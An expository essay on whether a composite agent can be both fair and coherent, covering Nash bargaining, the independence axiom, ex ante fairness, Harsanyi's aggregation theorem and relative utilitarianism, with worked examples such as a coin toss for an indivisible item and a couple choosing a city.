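# Can fair agents be combined into a coherent one? Nash bargaining, the independence axiom and composite agents

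## Lotteries, utility and bargaining: the ideas needed

A composite agent is a group, or a system with several parts, that acts as a single decision-maker, such as the partners in a firm signing a contract or a couple buying a house. Its members are the people, modules or objectives inside it. Two requirements for such an agent seem reasonable but conflict, even in very small cases. The first is that it should be fair to its members. The second is that, when it faces risk, it should choose in the orderly way that decision theorists expect of one rational person.

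*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) uses a simple example. An arbitrator must give a single indivisible item to one of two agents. Both want it, neither has the better claim, and both care only about who ends up with it. Tossing a coin looks fair, so the arbitrator might strictly prefer the toss to giving the item directly to either agent. But those are the toss's only two possible outcomes, and on the standard theory of choice under risk, no rational agent ranks a lottery above every one of its possible outcomes. Whether the arbitrator has made a mistake depends on what the theory requires and why, so we need to explain the theory first.

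### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Taking the train, for example, is a lottery over arriving on time and arriving late. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one entry, and a lottery can have other lotteries as its prizes. The notation pA + (1 − p)C means the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B.

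In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's ranking of lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them as four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
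4. Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any lottery C and any probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Critics have attacked all four assumptions. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are as different as teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach sixty. People object to continuity on the grounds that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, though the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* separately lists a fifth, background assumption that two lotteries with the same final probabilities are equally good, however the chances come about. For example, a chance to win £5,000 by tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as a chance to win it by drawing the one yellow ball among eight.

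Independence is the axiom that matters for the coin toss. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then mixing both with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves that ranking unchanged. C should not affect the ranking because if it comes up, the choice between A and B made no difference, and if it does not, the agent holds A or B and already knows which it prefers.

People do violate the independence axiom, and the best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In Stefánsson's version, one lottery pays £2,500 on 33 tickets out of 34 and nothing on the last, and the other option is £2,400 for certain. Many people take the certain £2,400. If each option is then mixed with a 66 per cent chance of nothing, the choice becomes a 33 per cent chance of £2,500 against a 34 per cent chance of £2,400, and many of the same people choose the chance of £2,500.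 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made this pair of choices himself and then decided on reflection that they were mistaken. Most economists still treat the axiom as a norm of rational choice, even though people violate it, while a number of philosophers think Allais's preferences are perfectly rational. Independence therefore had opponents before anyone objected to it on grounds of fairness, but their objection concerns one person's attitude to risk, whereas the arbitrator's preference for the toss concerns how chances are divided between people.

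### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here L is the lottery that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser. The formula shows why independence has to be among the axioms. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). Replacing A with B leaves the second term unchanged, so it cancels when the two lotteries are compared.

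The numbers come from the agent's preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The theorem therefore fixes the utility function up to its scale and zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways while measuring the same temperature.

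This freedom only becomes a problem when there is more than one agent. Suppose someone has one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to give to two travellers, who both have exactly the preferences just described. On the 0-to-1 scale, their utilities add up to 1.75 whichever traveller gets which trip. If we multiply the first traveller's utilities by ten, as the theorem allows, the total is 10.75 when she goes to Cardiff and 8.5 when she goes to Bangkok, even though nothing about either traveller has changed. One traveller might love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad option, and their choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

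Adding up utilities across people requires a further assumption about how their scales compare. A weighted-sum rule, which ranks options by a sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights, includes this assumption implicitly in its weights. Relative utilitarianism states it explicitly by rescaling each member's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Choosing how to compare the scales means deciding how much each person's gains count, which can't be settled by data on preferences.

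### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash found a way to avoid the comparison. He considers two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumes that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, and that each maximises expected utility.

A bargaining problem then consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that the two parties could reach by some agreement. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is what each gets if they reach none. The parties can also agree to let chance decide. If they can settle on X or on Y, they can settle on a coin toss between them, and because both maximise expected utility, the toss gives them utilities halfway along the straight line from X to Y. Other odds give the other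 points on that line, so the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Nash remarks that in some cases a "fair bargain" might just be an agreement to let a random method decide who gains.

Nash did not model the haggling. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only one solution meets them. In the modern form that Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give, there are four:

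- Efficiency: no feasible point is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point treat the parties alike, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the scale or zero point of one party's utility changes the numbers in the solution accordingly, and nothing else.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): removing options that were not chosen leaves the choice unchanged.

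Nash himself numbered only three of these, since he had built the freedom of scale into his utilities from the start. The one solution that satisfies all four is the feasible point, among those where both parties gain, with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

The Nash product is the parties' expected gains over the disagreement point, multiplied together. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the order of the options doesn't change. This property is called scale invariance.

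To prove this, we first rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point has u₁ + u₂ above 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1, and convexity guarantees that the step is feasible. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the line u₁ = u₂ and has one side along u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the feasible set were the whole square, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. The actual set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by IIA its solution is also (1, 1).

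Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility to each of them, and each person's utility for a set of objects is the sum of his utilities for the objects in it. In the swaps below, Jack always hands over the pen, the toy and the knife, and only what Bill gives in return varies.

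| Bill gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, whip, ball, bat | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| book, whip, bat | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| book, whip, ball, bat, box | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| book only | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The first row is the Nash solution, and no lottery among the possible swaps does better. If we instead add the utilities as printed, the second and fourth rows tie for best, which is odd because Jack gains nothing in the fourth. The tie also depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. If we multiply Jack's numbers by ten, the first row has a larger sum than either of those rows. The first row has the largest product at both scales.

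Whether a move raises the product depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Moving from the first row to the second raises Bill's gain by about 17 per cent and cuts Jack's by 20 per cent, so the move is not worth making. Baek and Farias state the general property that no feasible change from the Nash solution brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses. Many people call that fair, but it is a particular idea of fairness that takes the disagreement point as given, whether or not that point was fair.

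### Two conditions called independence

The independence axiom and Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) are easily confused because their names are so similar. The independence axiom restricts how an agent ranks lotteries. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it must still do so when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. IIA restricts how a choice may change when some options are removed, and it applies even if no lotteries are involved.

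The fifth assumption in Nash's paper is a form of the independence axiom, and it applies to Bill and to Jack separately. The seventh is IIA, and it applies to the pair. Nash never requires the pair, taken as one agent, to satisfy the independence axiom, and Peitler uses the arbitrator's coin to show that it does not.

IIA has long been the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, trace the criticism back to 1957 and describe the main rival to Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky noticed that under Nash's solution a party can lose when the feasible set grows. In one of Kapeller and Steinerberger's examples, adding options moves the solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with a monotonicity condition. Their solution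 gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still violates the independence axiom, because with one item and two agents it again selects the coin toss. Relative utilitarianism satisfies the independence axiom within any one bargaining problem but violates IIA. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the options are X = (3, 5), Y = (6, 3) and Z = (8, 0). The most the first agent can get is 8, and the most the second can get is 5. Dividing each agent's utility by that maximum and adding the results gives X 1.375, Y 1.35 and Z 1, so X wins. If Z is removed, the first agent's maximum falls to 6. X then scores 1.5 and Y scores 1.6, so Y wins. An argument against IIA is therefore not an argument against the independence axiom, or vice versa.

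### Fair chances and fair results

Ex ante fairness is fairness in the chances people have before a lottery is drawn, and ex post fairness is fairness in what they hold afterwards. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, describes two brothers, both football fanatics, who have a single ticket to the Super Bowl. If they toss a coin for it, the toss is fair ex ante because their chances are equal. It is unfair ex post because one brother gets the ticket and the other is left envious.

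Researchers who study the division of indivisible goods have defined both ideas precisely. One common standard is proportionality, which requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of what the whole collection is worth to that person. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) explains that a random division is proportional ex ante if each person's expected share meets this standard, while an ex post guarantee must hold in every division the lottery could produce. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) points out that a lottery giving the entire collection to one of n people, each equally likely to win, leaves nobody envious in expectation but is grossly unfair in every possible result.

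*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) compares allocating one item between two agents with allocating two equally valuable items between them. Tossing a coin for both items together is fair ex ante, but it is a bad idea because each agent could have one item. A toss is easier to defend with a single item. The only equal division then is to leave the item unused, so giving the agents equal chances is the only way to treat them equally without waste. The conflict with the independence axiom is strongest in this case, because we cannot avoid it by choosing a fairer outcome.

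People also seem to change their minds about which kind of fairness they want. In a laboratory experiment, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018, *When Fair Isn't Fair*) found that participants most commonly picked the ex ante fair option beforehand and switched to the ex post fair one afterwards.

The Nash product is an ex ante criterion because it multiplies expected gains. A composite agent that ranks lotteries by the Nash product is a fairness-respecting agent, because its ranking depends on how expected gains are spread over its members, not only on their weighted total. The arbitrator who insists on the coin is another example.

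### Two senses of "coherent"

Writers who say a rational agent must be coherent can mean two things. In the strict sense, an agent is coherent if it satisfies all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so by their theorem it maximises expected utility. In the weaker sense, it is coherent if its own choices never leave it with a worse result than it could have had.

Transitivity shows how the two senses connect. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B and B for C, then pay a little to swap C for A. It ends up with A again but has less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and an agent caught in one is incoherent in both senses.

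In this one decision, the arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss is incoherent only in the strict sense. Choosing the toss once leaves nobody worse off. Any loss would have to come from a series of choices, for instance if the arbitrator may toss again after the coin has landed.

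## How the Nash solution breaks the independence axiom

The arbitrator's preference for a coin toss matters because the Nash bargaining solution produces it too, and that solution is arguably the fairest rule for someone who cannot compare one person's utility with another's.

### Why the Nash solution counts as fair

Nash's axioms alone do little to show that his solution is fair. The economist Ken Binmore thought it a misunderstanding to read them as criteria for fair arbitration, and IIA in particular looks more like a condition on consistent choice than a principle of justice. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti accepts this criticism of the axioms but still defends the solution as fair. He replaces IIA with a principle from the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen.

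Under the Suppes-Sen principle, one result dominates another if it gives everyone more, either as it stands or after the parties swap positions. Gains of 3 and 8 dominate gains of 7 and 2, because swapping the first pair gives 8 and 3. Someone who wants the largest total has to agree with this ranking, and so does someone who cares only about the worst-off person. Sen valued the principle because it captures what those two rival views have in common.

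To apply it, we need to know how the parties' scales compare. Mariotti's arbitrator believes there is a fact about whether playing the trumpet means more to one person than playing the drums means to another, but has no way to find it out. The best policy is then to make a choice that would not turn out to be unfair if the fact became known. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always achieves this.

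Bill and Jack's barter shows how the proof works. The Nash solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Suppose an arbitrator instead picks a swap that gives them 14 and 4, and one unit on Jack's scale then turns out to be worth 2.9 units on Bill's. In Bill's units, the arbitrator's swap gives Bill 14 and Jack 11.6, and the Nash swap gives them 12 and 14.5. If they trade places in the Nash swap, Bill gets 14.5 and Jack gets 12, so both gain more than under the arbitrator's swap. This holds for any conversion rate between 2.8 and 3. No rate makes the arbitrator's swap, with places traded, better for both than the Nash swap, because the rate would have to be both above 3 and below 2.8.

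The general argument has the same two parts. First, trading places leaves the Nash product unchanged, so no outcome reached that way can dominate the Nash solution, which already has the largest possible product. Second, if a solution picks a point with a smaller product, the Nash point with places traded dominates it at some conversion rate.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails the test, even though it is efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant. In one of Mariotti's examples, it selects gains of about 0.78 and 0.69 when 0.725 and 0.8 are also feasible. Swapping the second pair gives 0.8 and 0.725, which is better for both agents. The Nash solution passes this test and a stricter one that also compares it with the average of any feasible result and its swapped version.

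Mariotti limits his claim to cases where the disagreement point deserves some weight, the parties' preferences over lotteries are known, and only utilities matter. In those cases, anyone who gives up the Nash solution must either compare utilities between the parties or risk an arrangement that nearly everyone would call unfair.

### The toss as the best option

The independence axiom applies to rankings of lotteries, and the Nash product turns Nash's solution into one:

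N(L) = (EU₁(L) − d₁)(EU₂(L) − d₂)

EU₁(L) is the first member's expected utility from lottery L, and d₁ is the utility that member gets without an agreement. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses this formula, with one factor per person, to compare random assignments. Its disagreement point is a completely random assignment, and it sets the product to zero if anyone's expected utility is lower than at that point. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) lists the product of utilities as a measure of social welfare that combines efficiency with fairness.

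Suppose the single indivisible item is worth 1 to each agent, not having it is worth 0, and neither agent gets it without an agreement. If the first agent receives the item with probability q and the second receives it otherwise, the Nash product is q(1 − q). This is 0 when the item goes directly to either agent and 1/4 when a fair coin toss decides, which is the highest value any lottery can reach.

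Let A be the item going to the first agent and B the item going to the second. The Nash product ranks them equally, so B is at least as good as A. The independence axiom requires this ranking to hold after we mix each option half and half with B. Mixing A with B gives the coin toss, and mixing B with itself gives B, so B must be at least as good as the toss. But the Nash product ranks the toss strictly higher, which violates the axiom. An expected-utility maximiser could not prefer the toss to both A and B, because the toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities and cannot be larger than both.

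Peitler shows how strong the preference for a toss is with a device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to one agent or the other with equal chances. The device's Nash product is ((1 − c)/2)², which is above zero for every c below 1. If c is 0.99, each agent has one chance in 200 of getting the item, and the rule still favours the device over handing the item to someone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also favours the device. The agents still care only about the result, and Peitler stipulates that the arbitrator has no favourite, so sparing feelings or preventing bias cannot justify the risk of destroying the item.

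That result is awkward for the Nash product, but it depends on the zeros. A product with a zero in it is zero, so the ranking treats leaving one agent with nothing as no better than destroying the item. The conflict with independence also arises without zeros, as the next case shows, in which everybody gains from every option.

### Alice, Bob and the chance of California

In an example from an online debate about the axiom, a married couple, Alice and Bob, have to decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like best and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They think the offer has an 80 per cent chance of coming and have agreed to take the job if it does. They still have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

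The numbers below are illustrative. Each person's disagreement point is 0, so their utilities are also their gains.

| Option | Bob | Alice | Nash product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| California | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.230 | 0.28 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.20 |

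If California is unavailable, Boston beats Atlanta by 0.100 to 0.060. If each city is instead the fallback in a plan with an 80 per cent chance of California, the plan with Atlanta wins by 0.230 to 0.180. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third lottery, here California, into both options in the same proportion should not change their ranking.

The reversal also happens when the chance of California is well below 80 per cent. If p is that chance, the plan ending in Atlanta scores 0.06 + 0.5p − 0.36p² and the plan ending in Boston scores 0.1 + 0.1p. The scores are equal at p = 1/9, and Atlanta is the better fallback for any p between 1/9 and 1. At p = 1 the scores are equal again, because California is certain and the fallback doesn't matter.

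The couple's choice changes because the Nash solution compares percentage gains and losses. Without California, moving from Boston to Atlanta triples Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by 80 per cent, so the product falls. With California in the plan, Bob expects 0.90 if the fallback is Boston. Changing the fallback to Atlanta lowers his expectation by only 9 per cent and raises Alice's by 40 per cent, so the product rises. Bob already gets most of the benefit from the chance of California, so the couple gives Alice the fallback she prefers. The usual defence of the couple relies on the same reasoning. Whether they should stick to Atlanta once the offer has failed to arrive is a separate question about sequential choice.

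### Weights that change with the problem

The Nash solution is closer to a weighted-sum rule than these reversals suggest. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two members' gains at the Nash point, and let h₁ and h₂ be their gains at any other feasible point. In the proof of Nash's theorem, we rescaled the utilities so that the Nash point became (1, 1), and no feasible point then had a sum above 2. On the original scales, this means that

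h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ ≤ 2

At the Nash point, the left-hand side equals 2, so the Nash point also maximises a weighted sum of the members' gains. Each member's weight is 1 divided by that member's gain at the Nash point, so a further unit counts for more when it goes to a member who gains less. With n members, the left-hand side equals n instead of 2.

These weights also protect groups. *Fair mixing* (2017) considers people who choose a lottery over options that each person either likes or dislikes. Suppose ten colleagues choose where to eat lunch this way. Four like the noodle bar and dislike the pizzeria, while the other six have the opposite tastes. A rule that maximises total utility sends everyone to the pizzeria every day. Maximising the Nash product instead gives the four, on average, at least a 40 per cent chance of eating somewhere they like. The noodle bar is worth 1 to each of them, so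 the inequality above limits the sum of their weights to 10, which requires their chances to average at least 4/10.

Within one problem, we can nearly always find fixed weights that agree with the Nash solution. But the weights depend on the members' gains, which differ from problem to problem. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose any lottery between Atlanta and Boston, but not California. The Nash solution gives Atlanta a probability of 37.5 per cent and each member an expected utility of 0.35. Because their gains are equal, their weights are too, and Atlanta and Boston tie with a summed utility of 0.7 each.

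If we restore the 80 per cent chance of California and let Alice and Bob choose any lottery as the fallback, the best fallback is Atlanta for certain. Bob's expected gain is 0.82 and Alice's is 0.28, so Alice's utility now has 2.9 times the weight of Bob's. With Bob's weight set to 1, Atlanta scores about 1.86 and Boston about 1.09.

An expected-utility maximiser could adopt either set of weights but would have to keep it. The couple would be indifferent between the cities in both problems with equal weights, and would prefer Atlanta in both with Alice's weight at 2.9. The Nash solution violates the axiom because it changes the weights when California enters the plan. On a graph of the two gains, a fixed weighted sum has straight, parallel indifference lines, so moving both options the same distance in the same direction cannot change which lies on the higher line. The Nash product's indifference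 curves are hyperbolas, so the same move can change which option lies on the higher curve.

### Other fair rules have the same problem

Peitler turns the coin example into an axiom for bargaining solutions, which he calls "no benefit of randomization". It requires that any option a solution selects when randomising is impossible remain among its selections when every lottery over the options is allowed. Any group that maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom, because a lottery is worth an average of its possible results and so cannot be worth more than the best of them.

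He proves that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both fail. His example contains every pair of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one is no greater than some number x. Take x = 0.2. The Nash product is highest at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), where it equals 0.2, so the Nash solution selects both. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (0.2, 0.2), the highest point at which the agents get equal shares of their maximum. Once lotteries are available, a fair coin toss between (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) gives expected utilities of (0.6, 0.6), and both solutions select only that point, dropping what they chose before.

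Nash worked only with convex sets, where lotteries are already available and this axiom imposes no constraint. Peitler therefore has to test versions of the two solutions that later economists extended to other sets, and a defender of Nash could blame the extension for the conflict. But the conflict also arises in Nash's own setting. With one item and every lottery allowed, the solution selects only the even coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser who ranked the toss best would have to rank each of its outcomes equally high, and so would select them too.

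Letting the group adopt new weights for each problem, which Peitler's definition of rationality permits, doesn't help either. That works when the edge of the feasible set is curved, so that a single point maximises the weighted sum. In the item case the edge is a straight line, so any weights that make its middle optimal make every other point on it equally good.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) draws the general conclusion that neither solution can be read as choosing the favourite option of a group whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. In the example of the item, only the even toss treats the two agents equally without waste, so every solution that is efficient and symmetric and always selects a single point breaks the independence axiom. Peitler's own alternative, relative utilitarianism, avoids this by selecting the whole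 line of tied points.

The maximin rule, which ranks options by the gain of whoever gains least, also breaks the independence axiom. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* treats it as the egalitarian measure of welfare. If we apply it to expected gains, the coin toss scores 1/2 and giving the item directly to either agent scores 0. The last column of the table shows that the rule also reverses its ranking of Alice and Bob's options. Boston scores 0.20 and Atlanta 0.10, but as fallbacks behind California, Atlanta scores 0.28 and Boston 0.20.

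All these rules first work out what each person can expect and then check how those expectations are spread. Reversing the two steps removes the violation. If Alice and Bob calculate the product for each city and then take the expected value of those products, the plan ending in Atlanta scores 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.172 and the plan ending in Boston scores 0.180, so Boston stays ahead. The couple now maximises expected utility, with the product as its utility function, but it no longer values fair chances. Either result of the coin toss has a product of 0, so the toss is worth 0, and the arbitrator has no reason to prefer it to giving the item directly to one person.

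### The Nash solution still satisfies IIA

None of this conflicts with Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Nash solution selects the option with the largest product, so removing options with smaller products doesn't change the choice. Alice and Bob's reversal doesn't violate Nash's condition, though California may look like an irrelevant option that changes their minds, because they never face a longer or shorter list of the same options. They choose first between two cities, then between two plans that each contain California. If we add California to the first list, it wins with a product of 0.200, and if we remove it, Boston wins again.

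Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, criticises IIA because removing options can change the parties' bargaining power, and IIA prevents the solution from reflecting that change. He keeps the condition only for problems in which all parties have the same maximum utility. The solutions that satisfy this weaker condition and some standard ones still multiply utilities, each first divided by that party's maximum, but the weights depend on the agreement being evaluated. Nakamura compares the procedure to an arbitrator who consults several inequality-averse experts and adopts the most favourable of their assessments. The Nash solution is at one extreme of this family and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is at the other.

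Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, object to a different part of the condition. When a solution may select several options at once, IIA implies that if two options are both selected from a set and one is still selected when the set grows, the other must be too. They describe a group that selects both an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total because it cannot rank them. Then a second equal outcome becomes available, which is better for everyone than the first. It seems reasonable to keep the unequal outcome and replace the old equal one with the new one, but IIA forbids this.

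The weaker conditions lead to solutions that are less decisive than Nash's. In one version, an option is better than another only if it has the higher Nash product under each of several weightings of the members. The couple can still violate the independence axiom under this rule. Suppose Alice and Bob consider all weightings that give Bob between 45 and 75 per cent of the total weight, where the weights are exponents on the two gains. Under every one of these weightings, Boston ranks above Atlanta, but the plan ending in Atlanta ranks above the plan ending in Boston. If the couple also included a weighting that gave Bob 30 per cent, they would avoid this reversal, but their preferences would be incomplete because they could no longer rank the two cities.

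Giving up IIA altogether would not settle the matter either, because Mariotti derives the Nash solution without it. Weakening IIA, however, makes room for other rules. Relative utilitarianism violates full IIA but satisfies Nakamura's weaker version, since dividing everyone's utility by the same maximum cannot change which option has the largest sum. A group willing to relax IIA can therefore keep the independence axiom within each bargaining problem, provided it also gives up its strict preference for the coin toss.

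## The view that a coherent group must maximise a weighted sum

Many economists would give up the coin toss and keep the independence axiom. They think a group facing risk should be as coherent as a rational person, and that such a group has to rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. On this view, the group can be fair only through its choice of weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

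The main argument for this view is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises about a group of n members who face lotteries over some set of outcomes:

1. Each member's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so each member i has a utility function uᵢ.
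2. The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms, so the group has a utility function U.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If nobody finds L worse than M and at least one member strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers L. Economists call this the strong Pareto principle.

It follows that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

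U(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Peitler and Schlag mention that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and they give a short one of their own. A case with two members and four outcomes shows how it works. Each member may or may not receive a prize worth 1, so the outcomes are that neither gets one, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. A toss between "only the first" and "only the second" gives each member an expected utility of 1/2. So does a toss between "neither" and "both". The members are indifferent between these two tosses, so the group must be too. Since the group maximises expected utility,

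U(first) + U(second) = U(neither) + U(both)

If we set U(neither) to 0, the group's utility for both prizes is the sum of its utilities for each prize alone, and those two utilities are the weights.

For the general case, Peitler and Schlag write the members' utilities in a table with one column per outcome. If one column is a combination of the others, as "both" is here, they can construct two lotteries that every member finds equally good. The group's indifference between them then fixes its utility for that outcome. The remaining columns are independent, so whatever utilities the group gives those outcomes, some weighted sum of the members' utilities matches them.

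The first premise gives each member a utility function. The third makes the group's valuation of a lottery depend only on each member's expected utility, and the second makes that dependence linear. The indifference half of the Pareto principle is enough to produce a weighted sum, but it allows negative weights, so a group could count a member's satisfaction against an option. The other half of the principle makes the weights positive.

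The Nash product satisfies the Pareto principle as long as everyone gains, but it violates the second premise. Maximising the expected value of the product instead, which removed the conflict with independence in Alice and Bob's case, violates the third. In the example of the prizes, the toss between "only the first" and "only the second" scores 0 under that rule, because each result has a product of 0. A 49 per cent chance of both prizes ranks higher, although each member would prefer the toss. The theorem therefore excludes a concern for equal results as well as for equal chances. The group has to be indifferent between this toss and the one between "neither" and "both", even though only the latter leaves the members equal.

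Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, set out his objection and try to answer it. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe a person's choices among lotteries and need not measure her welfare, so their sum need not be total welfare. The economist John Weymark added that even the plain sum is a matter of notation. If we replace each member's utilities by their square roots, they still rank the options in the same order, but the group's utility becomes a weighted sum of squares.

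Fleurbaey and Mongin start with an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured without reference to lotteries. They assume the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The extended ranking must still follow total welfare on sure outcomes, and by Harsanyi's theorem it must also follow a weighted sum of the members' lottery-based utilities. If the members' preferences are diverse enough, it follows that each member's welfare and lottery-based utility differ only in scale and zero point.

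The answer works for anyone who accepts that the observer's ranking can be extended in this way, but Sen's followers need not accept it. This dispute matters less for a composite agent, because partners in a firm, for example, need a consistent ranking of contracts whether or not it measures their welfare. But if Sen is right, giving equal weight to two people's lottery-based utilities may not treat them equally.

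### Merging on the Pareto frontier

In online debates about merging AI systems, some people defend the weighted sum without assuming the independence axiom for the group. Suppose two AIs that each maximise expected utility agree to build a successor to act for both. They would be foolish to choose one design if another gave both more expected utility. So their expected utilities should lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points from which neither can gain unless the other loses.

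Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that this leads to a weighted sum. Two players jointly own a machine and choose a policy for it, which fixes what it will do after every possible series of observations. The machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to pick one of several policies, so the set of feasible pairs of expected utilities is convex. At any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. A policy is therefore on the frontier if and only if, for some weights that are not negative, it maximises

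w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂

Where the frontier is curved, the weights pick out one point and the machine doesn't need to randomise. Along a flat stretch, every point maximises the same sum, and players who want a point in the middle can toss a coin at the start to decide which of the two end policies the machine will follow. The frontier for a single indivisible item is entirely flat, so two AIs that both want the item might toss a coin for it and then build a successor that maximises expected utility and has no preference for coin tosses.

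Under this argument, Alice and Bob could still use the Nash solution once, to bargain over a complete plan that covers what they will do with and without the job in California. They could then keep the weights implicit in that solution, and would rank Atlanta above Boston both before and after hearing about the job. On this view, their mistake is to bargain again, and so change the weights, each time they face a new problem.

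The argument establishes only efficiency. Critch points out that a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is also on the frontier. Where the frontier is flat, a policy that maximises the agreed sum could leave one player worse off than with no agreement, so the players have to specify the point they want as well as the weights.

### Relative utilitarianism

If the members' utilities are already comparable, impartiality is enough to determine a fair group's weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds to Harsanyi's premises the condition that swapping the members' positions does not change the ranking, which makes the weights equal. According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi himself thought equal weights needed no extra ethical assumption, because they followed from the rational preferences of someone who took an impersonal view of society.

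Relative utilitarianism is meant for groups that cannot compare utilities directly. Peitler defends it with a different idea of fairness from the one behind the coin toss. He thinks an arbitrator is fair if she gives every party equal consideration, even if their expected results are unequal. In support, he cites the American Arbitration Association, which promises fair decisions but reports that its arbitrators find clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about the coin toss, because one side has the better claim in most legal disputes, while neither agent has a better claim to the item in the example.

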